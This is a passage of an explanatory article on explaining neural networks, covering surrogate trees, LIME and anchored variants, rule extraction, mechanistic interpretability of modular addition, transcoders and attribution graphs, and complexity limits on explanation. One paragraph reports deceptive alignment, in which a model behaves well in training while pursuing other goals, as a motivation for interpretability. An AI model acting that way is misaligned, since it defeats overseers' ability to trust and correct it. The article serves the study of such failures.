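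Craven and Shavlik tried it on four datasets and compared the trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns from the data directly:

| Data | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
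| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that imitated a network were more accurate and smaller than those that learned from the data alone. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions and C4.5's averaged 155. C4.5 is a weak baseline by current standards, since newer programs can search for the best small tree, but the result shows that training a tree to imitate a network can be a good way to get a readable model.

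The promoter data show a limit of the method, because the tree's predictions matched the correct answers more often than they matched the network's. With only two possible answers, the figures imply that the tree and the network were both wrong on about 3.8% of cases, while the network was wrong on 9.4%. The tree therefore reproduced only about two in five of the network's mistakes. On the heart disease data, the same calculation gives about nine in ten. When a surrogate is meant to help find a model's errors, the share of mistakes it reproduces is worth checking as well as its overall fidelity.

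These networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units, but researchers still use the same approach. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, trained networks to predict which recipes from an Italian cooking website people would prefer. They then queried the networks and fitted logical rules with penalties to the answers. Such a rule might take two points off any recipe that contains fish. They fitted rules both to a whole network and to small regions of its inputs, and used fidelity as one of their main measures. The time this took rose exponentially with the size of the dataset, so they first compressed the features into fewer combinations.

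### Three yes-or-no features

A fidelity figure depends on which inputs the developer counts. Suppose a bank's model uses three features of a loan applicant: whether the person is an existing customer (a), has a steady income (b) and has a guarantor (c). The model approves existing customers if they have a steady income, and new applicants if they have a guarantor. Someone proposes the one-line surrogate "return b", which approves anyone with a steady income.

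| a: customer | b: income | c: guarantor | Model | "Return b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No | **Yes** |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| No | No | No | No | No |

The surrogate agrees with the model on six of the eight kinds of applicant, so its fidelity is 75% if all eight are equally common. A tree that splits on a first, and then on b or c, has four leaves and a fidelity of 100%.

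Now suppose that 90% of applicants are existing customers, while b and c are still as likely to be yes as no. The fidelity of "return b" becomes

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

Only the mix of applicants has changed. The surrogate still omits guarantors, and it does no better than chance for new applicants. A bank that quoted the 95% to a new applicant would be giving a figure based almost entirely on applicants who aren't new.

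The bank could also say "for existing customers, the model goes by income". This statement is exact and barely longer than the original. It doesn't describe how the model treats new applicants, but they can see that it doesn't apply to them.

### A surrogate for a single decision

Restricting a surrogate to a region where it works is the idea behind LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They ask that it at least match the model's behaviour near the input in question. For a model f and an input x, LIME looks for the simple model g that gives the lowest value of

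L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The second term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. It might be the number of features with a nonzero weight. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for longer ones, which amounts to a strict limit. The first term is the imitation error near x:

L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over altered copies z of the input.

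The squared term measures how far the surrogate's output is from the model's. z′ describes the altered copy z in terms a reader can follow, such as a list of the words or image patches that remain. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and the copy grows, so disagreements far from x hardly count. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls.

The bank's model is small enough to do this by hand, using all eight inputs. Take an existing customer with a steady income and no guarantor, whom the model approves. Write yes as 1 and no as 0, and choose σ so that each changed feature divides the weight by nine. The weighted sum with the lowest imitation error is

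g = −0.72 + 0.8a + 0.9b + 0.1c.

For this applicant it gives 0.98, close to the model's output of 1. With a limit of two features, LIME would keep a and b, which is right, because losing either the customer status or the income would have led the model to reject the application.

For a customer who also has a guarantor, the best sum is 0.9b + 0.1c, and a has no weight. This is also right, because the model would still have approved the loan on the basis of the guarantor if that person had been a new applicant. The two customers receive different explanations of the same model, and each explanation is a reasonable guide to the effect of small changes in that customer's case.

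Real inputs have too many variants to list, so LIME samples them at random, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the sampling makes LIME's explanations uncertain. A user can check how much an explanation varies by running LIME several times on the same input.

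An approximate explanation can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction prominently featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Readers could see from this that the classifier relied on an accident of the data and would fail elsewhere, even without knowing its exact procedure.

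LIME cannot explain some other kinds of behaviour. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain the decision, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the model's output changes erratically even close to x, no weighted sum will fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating each explanation's fidelity on the samples and showing the user that estimate, which would at least reveal a poor fit.

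### Surrogates as idealizations

Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, and other critics add that it works differently from the model it explains and so offers only a rationalization. The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts both points but argues that a surrogate can still give people significant understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same two faults.

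One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas through a constant R. The law treats molecules as if they took up negligible space and didn't attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. A student who learns the law still understands something about why the pressure in a sealed container rises when it heats up.

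Fleisher thinks that LIME's simplifications help in the same ways as idealizations in science. The ideal gas law is simple enough to use, and so is LIME's weighted sum of a few features. Physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero, which also signals that it makes little difference under ordinary conditions. LIME's greyed-out image patches likewise mark the parts of a picture that made little difference to the model's output. Other idealizations remove influences that do matter, to bring out one pattern. Biologists who study why vampire bats share food have modelled them as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This removes the accidents of inheritance and makes it easier to see how returning favours benefits the bats. Similarly, LIME leaves out the effects of large changes, which lets a loan applicant see what a modest rise in income would do.

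Fleisher defends surrogates in principle. He concedes that current methods often disagree about which features matter, and he would judge each surrogate as scientists judge a model, by how accurate its predictions are.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, takes a similar position under the name "bounded factivity". On this view, an approximate explanation can be a source of knowledge if it is true within limits that its users explicitly acknowledge. Users must know where and how it departs from the model, and must test its predictions. Oh also argues that a readable model of a disease is itself only an approximation of the disease, so anyone who accepts it has no general reason to reject an approximation of a network. The comparison is fair, but a doctor who uses a surrogate has a second approximation to worry about, because the surrogate approximates a network that itself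 approximates the disease.

Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. They used explanations of their networks' predictions to look for signs of the disease, which led them to the fat cells around the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. They then measured the distances and found that islets lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, in an analysis that accounted for age, sex and body mass index. The explanations were heat maps and similar methods, which do not fit a simpler model as LIME does, but the example shows how an approximate explanation can be useful. It gave the researchers something to measure, and they based their conclusion on the measurements.

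### Who knows the limits?

The gas law is safe to use because physicists know when it fails. At high pressure or low temperature, they can switch to the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of molecules. Someone who receives a list of five important features from LIME usually has no guide to when the list fails. By Oh's standard, that list isn't yet a bounded approximation. Oh also admits that nobody has made the standard measurable or settled how much of a limit is enough.

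For the three-feature model, "For existing customers, the model goes by income" is a good idealization because it leaves out guarantors and specifies the applicants for whom that is harmless. "The model goes by income, with 95% fidelity" also leaves out guarantors but doesn't specify those applicants, so the reader knows that it fails for one applicant in twenty but not which ones.

Fleisher's comparison is weakest where it concerns features with a weight of zero. Suppose someone fits a weighted sum to the bank's model with all eight inputs counting equally. The best one is

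g = 0.5b + 0.5c.

Customer status has a weight of zero in the weighted sum, although in the model it decides which of the other two features counts. A physicist leaves out the attraction between molecules because independent evidence shows that its effect is small, but a fitting program leaves out a feature whenever including it doesn't improve the fit, which can happen because a weighted sum can't express what the feature does. A reader who took the zero to mean that customer status is unimportant would be badly wrong about this model.

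Stating the limits of every explanation would make explanations longer, and *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns against explanations that are true to the model but unusable. The bank's limit can be stated in three words, but for a network with hundreds of features, someone would first have to find the region where a short statement holds, and that region may not have a short description.

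A scientist who wants to learn about diabetes faces a further problem, because even an explanation with clearly marked limits describes the network rather than the disease. Oh and Jin distinguish two kinds of scientific claim. A how-possibly claim proposes a mechanism that might produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually claim identifies the one that does. They argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation can't establish a how-actually claim without outside support, and that even a serious how-possibly claim needs some.

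This is narrower than Oh's earlier defence, but the pancreas study still fits it. The researchers measured the distance between islets and fat cells directly in the tissue, and the suggestion that the fat cells affect how the islets work remains a hypothesis. The objection also matters less to a loan applicant than to a biologist, because the applicant is asking about the bank's model and needs an explanation that is true only of that model.

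### Faithful on average, wrong for the applicant

Local surrogates are supposed to be right near the case in question. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) show that they can have high fidelity in that neighbourhood and still fail on the cases that matter most to the reader. They separate two kinds of error. With the model's two possible decisions written as −1 and +1,

fidelity error = the average of ¼(g(z) − f(z))² over random inputs z near x,

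relevance error = the probability that f(z) ≠ f(x), given that g(z) = g(x).

Relevance error measures how often the model treats an input differently from x, counting only the nearby inputs that the surrogate can't distinguish from x, whereas fidelity error covers all the nearby inputs. In their example, a bank approves a loan and cites an income of at least 65,000 and a low debt-to-income ratio. If the model would refuse 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. Relevance error measures something close to what people want from a reason, since they expect others with the same reason to get the same decision.

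One of the two errors can be small when the other is large. In the example of the bank where 90% of applicants are existing customers, the model refuses a loan to a new applicant who has a steady income but no guarantor. The surrogate "return b" agrees with the model on 95% of all applicants, but the only fact it uses about this applicant is the steady income. The model approves 95% of applicants with a steady income, so the relevance error is 0.95. The explanation "new applicant, no guarantor" has a relevance error of zero.

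In that case the surrogate gives the wrong answer for the very applicant whose decision it is meant to explain. LIME's objective allows this, because x is only one of many points that the weighted sum has to fit. Koriche and colleagues add the requirement that g(x) = f(x), which they call anchoring. They prove that an anchored weighted sum with at most k nonzero weights satisfies

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−s))^k × fidelity error,

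where s measures how tightly the random inputs cluster around x. For k = 5 and s = 1, the multiplier is about 4.8, so a fidelity error of 0.02 guarantees a relevance error below 0.1. The guarantee is useful because calculating the relevance error of a neural network's explanation exactly is not practical, whereas anyone can estimate fidelity error by sampling. It works in one direction only, since an explanation with a low relevance error may still fit badly elsewhere.

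Koriche and colleagues then compared LIME with their anchored method on neural networks for 16 datasets, explaining ten predictions for each with five nonzero weights. LIME's surrogate missed the model's output at x in all 160 cases, though often by little. In 7 of the 80 cases with a yes-or-no decision it missed by more than 1, on a scale where the two decisions are only 2 apart. These are average errors for four of the datasets:

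| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Adult | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |

LIME had lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets, but higher relevance error on 15 and a tie on the other. A developer who chose between the methods by fidelity would therefore usually have picked the one with less relevant explanations. Koriche and colleagues describe such an explanation as "faithful on average while being wrong precisely where the user reads it".

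The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. LIME's relevance error was typically about 1.3 times that of the anchored method, but the errors varied widely between predictions, and there were only ten predictions per dataset. The networks were small, and the researchers had converted every feature into yes-or-no form. Taking more samples didn't help LIME, even at 100,000 per explanation. Koriche and colleagues point out that biased measurements or deliberate manipulation can distort the results of surrogate methods of this kind.

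The better method in the comparison also fits surrogates, so these results don't count against surrogates in general. A fast version of it took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation and did about as well as the exact version, so a developer who uses LIME has little reason not to add anchoring. But anchoring doesn't make a short explanation sufficient. On the Nomao data, even the anchored explanations had a relevance error of 0.225, so more than one in five of the nearby cases that fitted an explanation would have received the opposite decision. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the limit from one nonzero weight to eight, each increase lowered the anchored method's relevance error but made the explanation longer.

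## The case for reverse-engineering the trained model

A surrogate imitates a model's outputs, so even a perfect match doesn't show how the model produces them. Reverse-engineering aims to recover the procedure the model uses. Researchers were attempting this by the late 1980s, when they began translating small neural networks into if-then rules, and they soon disagreed about how much of the network to examine.

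### Rules from inside the network

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on these methods, using a 1995 distinction between query-based and decompositional methods. Query-based methods, which this literature calls "pedagogical", use only the network's inputs and outputs. One example is TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing program. Decompositional methods use the weights to produce a rule for each hidden and output unit, then chain these rules together to link the inputs to the outputs.

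Decompositional methods were expected to be more faithful than query-based ones because their rules follow the steps a network takes to reach its outputs. They can therefore distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different steps, which a query-based method can't do.

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) reverse-engineered networks that classified stretches of DNA. A unit in such a network becomes active if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If every input is 0 or 1, the unit is equivalent to a logical rule. Their program, MofN, groups inputs with similar weights and gives each group its average weight. Suppose a unit has three inputs with a weight of 6.1, four with a weight of 1.1, and a threshold of 11. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which isn't enough, but two strong inputs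 add up to 12.2. The weak inputs never make a difference, so the rule is "active if at least two of the three strong inputs are on".

This required favourable conditions. The units had to be almost fully on or almost fully off. Towell and Shavlik also built each network from rules in the biological literature, which gave its units names, and they assumed that training didn't change what the units stood for.

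Even then, the rules failed to reproduce most of the networks' mistakes. In one task, recognising promoters (the sites where a cell starts to read a gene), the rules agreed with the network on 98% of the training examples it classified correctly, but on only 10% of those it got wrong. In the other task, the figures were 95% and 31%. Towell and Shavlik blame the many weak connections that the rules leave out, whose effects add up. They write that only copying a unit exactly can limit how rules will differ from a reasonably complex network. So a method that starts from the weights can still lose fidelity when it simplifies them.

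Most networks didn't meet the conditions anyway. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, pointed out that a single hidden unit in an ordinary network typically has no clear meaning, because the network spreads its representations over many units. He instead used the weights to prove rules about the network as a whole. One network modelled a robot arm that could hit the table it stood on, and one candidate rule was that the arm is safe if its second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and its third at 27.3 degrees or less. To check such a rule, the program assumes that the inputs meet its conditions but the output is "unsafe". It then works back and forth through the layers, narrowing the range of values that each unit could have. If no consistent values remain, no counterexample exists, so the rule must hold for the network.

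That rule covered 17.1% of the arm's possible positions, and about 11 rules covered half of them. But even though the network had just five hidden units, 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions was curved and each rule described a box. Thrun's rules have perfect fidelity where they apply, but they don't describe the steps between input and output. He also doubted that compact rules could accurately describe every network, writing, "Neural networks are their own best description." Research on rule extraction declined after the 1990s, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues think may reflect a general loss of interest in neural networks.

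### Why look for the mechanism

Interest in how networks work internally returned once networks were large and widely used. People can test a large model on only a tiny share of its possible inputs, and a surrogate that matches the model on all of those may still diverge from it on the rest. The model's own mechanism produces the output for every input, including the untested ones. For example, anyone who has followed the arithmetic of Olah's two-unit network knows, without running it, that it will output 1,000,000 for −1,000,000.

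The argument matters most when a model's behaviour in tests may not be representative. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the usual safety measures work on behaviour. For example, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers or ask testers to provoke bad ones. Barez and colleagues say these measures aren't robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals.

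Advocates conclude that researchers should derive an explanation from the weights and test it by intervention, that is, by changing part of the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypotheses against the model's behaviour. If a test fails, they revise the division or the hypotheses and start again. The goal is a readable algorithm that could be written as pseudocode.

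A surrogate may happen to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs correctly, but unlike the mechanism, it gives no reason to expect this. The mechanism's advantage depends on how much of it researchers have found, since an unusual input may rely on a part of the model that nobody has studied.

### Addition on a circle

The best case for reverse-engineering comes from a network that does modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to take two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network soon memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

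The network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. This works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is an angle of w = 30° and 9 plus 5 is 2.

First, the procedure turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The number 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

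cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These values belong to an angle of 60°, which is 2 on the clock. Taking the remainder requires no separate step, because 420° and 60° are the same position. Finally, each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8 on the opposite side.

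With 113 positions on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. The network solves this by adding up the scores from five circles. Going from one number to the next means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

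Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network does this. They broke down the numbers that represent its inputs into waves of 56 different frequencies, and only six frequencies had any notable strength. Later parts of the network used five of them. They also checked the identities. For one of the five frequencies, the quantity that the network reads from its units was mainly

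44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

The cosine identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are. Of the layer's 512 units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

The remaining evidence came from ablation, removing or overwriting part of a model to see how its output changes. The researchers measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. When they overwrote the activations of all 433 units with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy stayed the same. When they deleted everything from the output scores except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss of about 4.73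 from giving every answer an equal probability.

This is much stronger evidence than agreement in outputs, because it covers the steps in between. A different way of adding numbers would probably have failed several of these checks. The account is not quite complete, since the five waves explain 95% of the variation in the scores and 79 units don't follow the formulas closely. The parts it leaves out seem to hurt the network's performance slightly, so a reader can ignore them when learning how the network adds, but not when studying its remaining errors.

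Each new network needs its own analysis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple one-layer networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers did for the same task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

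Multiplication seemed for some time to have no such tidy explanation, because networks trained on it appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network uses only a few, as in addition, when the numbers are written as powers of a single base and ordered by exponent. If the modulus is prime, a suitable base gives every number except 0, and multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. With modulus 7 and base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that looks unreadable may therefore have a simple mechanism, but someone has to think of the right terms in which to describe it.

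### From units to transcoders

Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models will need automated methods. Language models also have the problem Thrun described. A single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say in *Circuit Tracing* that this is likely because a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. If so, even a complete list of what each unit does would help little.

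Transcoders are a way around this. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them to imitate the layers that process information at each word separately. (The attention layers stay as they are.) A transcoder receives the same input x as the original layer but has far more units, which researchers call features. These are unrelated to the input features of a table, such as age or weight. The transcoder computes

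z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), output = W₂z + b₂,

where z lists the activations of the features and the W's and b's are numbers tuned in training. Training minimises

(difference between the layer's output and the transcoder's output)² + λ × (sum of the activations in z).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero on any given input. Suppose λ is 0.01. A transcoder with a reconstruction error of 0.1 and activations that add up to 60 has a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. One with an error of 0.3 and activations that add up to 20 has a total of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Training minimizes the total, so it favors the second transcoder, even though that one imitates the layer less accurately. The penalty is meant to make the features readable. In one test, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the texts that most activated each of 50 random features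 and found a clear pattern for 41 of them.

Transcoders also make it easier to follow connections between layers. How much one feature contributes to a later one at the same word is the product

(activation of the earlier feature) × (strength of the connection between them),

and the strength is the same for every input. Researchers can therefore learn something about a feature before they run any text through the model. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which pieces of words would most strongly activate a certain feature. The list included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

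### How researchers draw an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used a version of the transcoder in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Replacing the original layers throughout a model with transcoders produces a replacement model. The largest one they trained for an 18-layer test model chose the same next word as the original in 50% of cases. That would be low fidelity for a surrogate, even though they had left out the easiest cases.

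Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. It includes error terms that correct whatever the transcoders got wrong, and it keeps the original model's attention patterns on that prompt. All its activations and outputs then match the original's exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that equals a complicated function at one point and departs from it further away. The local replacement model also resembles an anchored LIME explanation, except that it imitates the inside of the original model as well as its output.

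An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's steps on one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. Each arrow has a value that shows how much one node contributes to another, and the total input to a feature is the sum of the values of the arrows that lead to it. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a strength of 0.5, the arrow between them has a value of 2.

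A full graph can have millions of arrows between its nodes, even for a short prompt. A program removes the nodes and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain. Researchers label them by hand, mostly from the texts that activate them, and group related features. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the attention layers moved it.

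### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have reached the same answer by identifying the state and then its capital, or by using a link between Dallas and Austin that it had memorised from similar sentences in its training data.

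In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", because it promotes the names of capitals as the next word. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both contribute to "say Austin", which promotes the answer. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step route.

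Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups, then tested this account on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by multiplying its activations by a negative number. If a group normally adds 3 to some later activation, multiplying by −1 makes it subtract 3, which lowers that activation by 6. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened but "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

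In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't account for this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

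Outputs alone also can't show when a step occurs. In one example, the model completed a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line. The researchers could change the final word by altering those features at the line break, but altering them elsewhere had no effect. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

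### What the graph describes

An attribution graph directly describes the replacement model. Researchers fit transcoders to imitate a network's layers, much as a bank might fit a decision tree to imitate its loan model, so this form of reverse-engineering also relies on an approximation. The arrow from Dallas to Texas exists in the local replacement model for that prompt, but Claude 3.5 Haiku may not contain a matching step, because a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. Nanda and colleagues didn't have this problem with modular addition because they found their waves in the network's own weights and activations.

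Lindsey and colleagues accept this. They say the graphs can't establish anything about the original model with certainty, and treat them as hypotheses. But they reply that the interventions take place in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento", and the replacement model was used only to suggest what to change.

The reply is good, but some of the results are less independent of the graph than they appear. When researchers change a feature, they hold the affected layers at the altered values up to a chosen layer. Effects on other features before that point automatically agree with the graph, so they don't test it. Later features can respond differently from what the graph predicts, either because it omits other mechanisms or because some of its indirect steps don't exist in the original model. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight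 to changes in the model's output. The swap is therefore stronger evidence that a representation of the state influences the answer than that every arrow along the way is correct.

Interventions can also show where an explanation is too simple. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit was unchanged, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The separate paths seem to be real, but the researchers can't yet predict exactly what happens when one is disrupted.

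### Aims and prospects in 2026

Advocates want to use knowledge of a model's mechanisms to detect and correct dangerous behaviour and to judge whether the model is fit for its purpose. Barez and colleagues describe several approaches. Researchers in ambitious interpretability seek a complete account of how a model works, while those in pragmatic interpretability start from a particular safety task and judge methods by how much they help with it. Other researchers are trying to automate the analysis or to have models explain their own internal states. Sawant and Krejčí also discuss attempts to turn a network's representations into logical rules that a computer can run, which comes close to what Towell and Shavlik wanted.

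Current methods fall well short of the ambitious goal. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they regard their published examples as a biased sample of successes. They compare the method to a microscope and think the field, like early biology, still needs careful description before it can have a settled theory. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

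Understanding part of the mechanism may be enough for the pragmatic goal. If changing a feature reliably changes a harmful output, developers can use that feature to monitor or steer the model without understanding the rest of it. Predicting a model's behavior on untried inputs is much harder, because any mechanism the account leaves out could make the prediction wrong. So far, researchers have come close to a complete account only for small networks, such as the one that adds numbers on a circle.

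## Whether a simpler explanation must be a less faithful one

Pruning an attribution graph makes it easier to read but leaves out some of the model's behaviour, and a short decision tree that imitates a network fails to match its output in some cases. Better methods might reduce these omissions and mismatches, but some theorists argue that no method can eliminate them.

### A limit from description length

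The argument measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. A function that always answers yes has a very short program, while one whose answers follow no pattern may need a program that lists them all. Changing the programming language changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits. No method can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every function.

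In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses this measure to prove a "complexity gap theorem". Let f be a model and g an explanation that also gives an output for every input, and let K denote Kolmogorov complexity. If K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

The proof is short. Suppose that f and g agreed on every input. They would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. (Rao requires g to be simpler by some constant margin, but the argument works without one if the same language measures both.)

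The theorem also limits explanations of a model's mechanism. If an account of the steps is complete enough for someone to carry them out, it is a program for f, so it can't be much shorter than K(f).

However, the theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation makes at least one error. A model with 100 yes-or-no inputs might follow a one-line rule except on one arbitrary combination, where it gives the opposite answer. Specifying that combination takes about 100 bits. An explanation that omits it is much shorter and is wrong on only one of the 2^100 combinations, which no user is likely to encounter.

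### Counting functions and explanations

For most functions, a short explanation does much worse than that. A model with ten yes-or-no inputs has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. It can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^1024 possible functions. The number of explanations of at most 500 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^500 = 2^501 − 1,

and each describes at most one function. Fewer than one function in 2^523 therefore has an exact explanation of that length. (Five hundred bits hold about 62 characters of ordinary text. A table of all the answers takes 1,024 bits.)

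Accepting some errors doesn't help much. A 500-bit explanation with a fidelity of 90% may be wrong on up to 102 of the 1,024 inputs. There are fewer than 2^479 ways to choose the wrong inputs, so the explanations together cover fewer than 2^501 × 2^479 = 2^980 functions, which is still fewer than one function in 2^44, or about one in 18 trillion.

Rao also considers models whose inputs and outputs are numbers. Suppose that each of d inputs lies between 0 and 1, and that the output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Someone can divide the space of inputs into small cells and state one output for each cell. If no output may be wrong by more than δ, the explanation needs at most on the order of

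(L ÷ δ)^d × log(L ÷ δ) bits.

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, this method takes 5 cells for one input, 64 for two and about 1.1 trillion for ten. With ten inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cells by 1,024. The length grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but for a fixed number of inputs it grows only as a power of 1/δ.

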